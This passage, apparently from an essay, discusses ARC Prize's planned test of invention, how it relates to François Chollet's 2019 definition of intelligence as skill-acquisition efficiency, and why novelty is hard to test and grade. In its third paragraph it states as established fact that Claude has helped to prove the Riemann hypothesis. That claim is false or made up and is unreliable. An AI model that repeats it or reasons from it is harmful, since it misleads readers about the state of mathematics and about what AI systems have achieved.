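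By planning this test, ARC Prize concedes that a system could match or beat people at working out rules from a few examples, and do so efficiently, yet still lack part of what it means by general intelligence. That fits its recent description of few-shot generalization as *a* core aspect of intelligence better than it fits the 2019 definition, which equated intelligence with efficiency at acquiring skills. Chollet could reconcile the two by treating invention as another skill that a general learner should be able to acquire. His definition would then stand, and only the puzzles would have been too narrow. He could also argue that inventing depends on induction, because an inventor has to understand how things work before improving them. Either way, a perfect score on the first three versions would not settle whether a system has general intelligence.

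It may be difficult to test invention on the same principles as the earlier tests. The tasks are meant to be easy for ordinary people, and although most people can improvise a doorstop, few have ever had an idea that was new to the world. If an idea only has to be new to the solver, training coverage becomes a bigger problem than before, because a model trained on most of what people have published may be recalling the idea. Someone also has to judge whether an invention is any good, whereas a grid is either right or wrong.

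Recent mathematics has also made it harder to say what people can do that AI can't. ARC Prize's overview says that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery, but Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. ARC Prize's answer, as Faisal summarizes it, is that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. On that view, people still have to come up with the problems. A test of that ability would need tasks with no stated question. ARC-AGI-3 has already tried this on a small scale by not telling players how to win, but each of its games did have a way to win that the designers knew.
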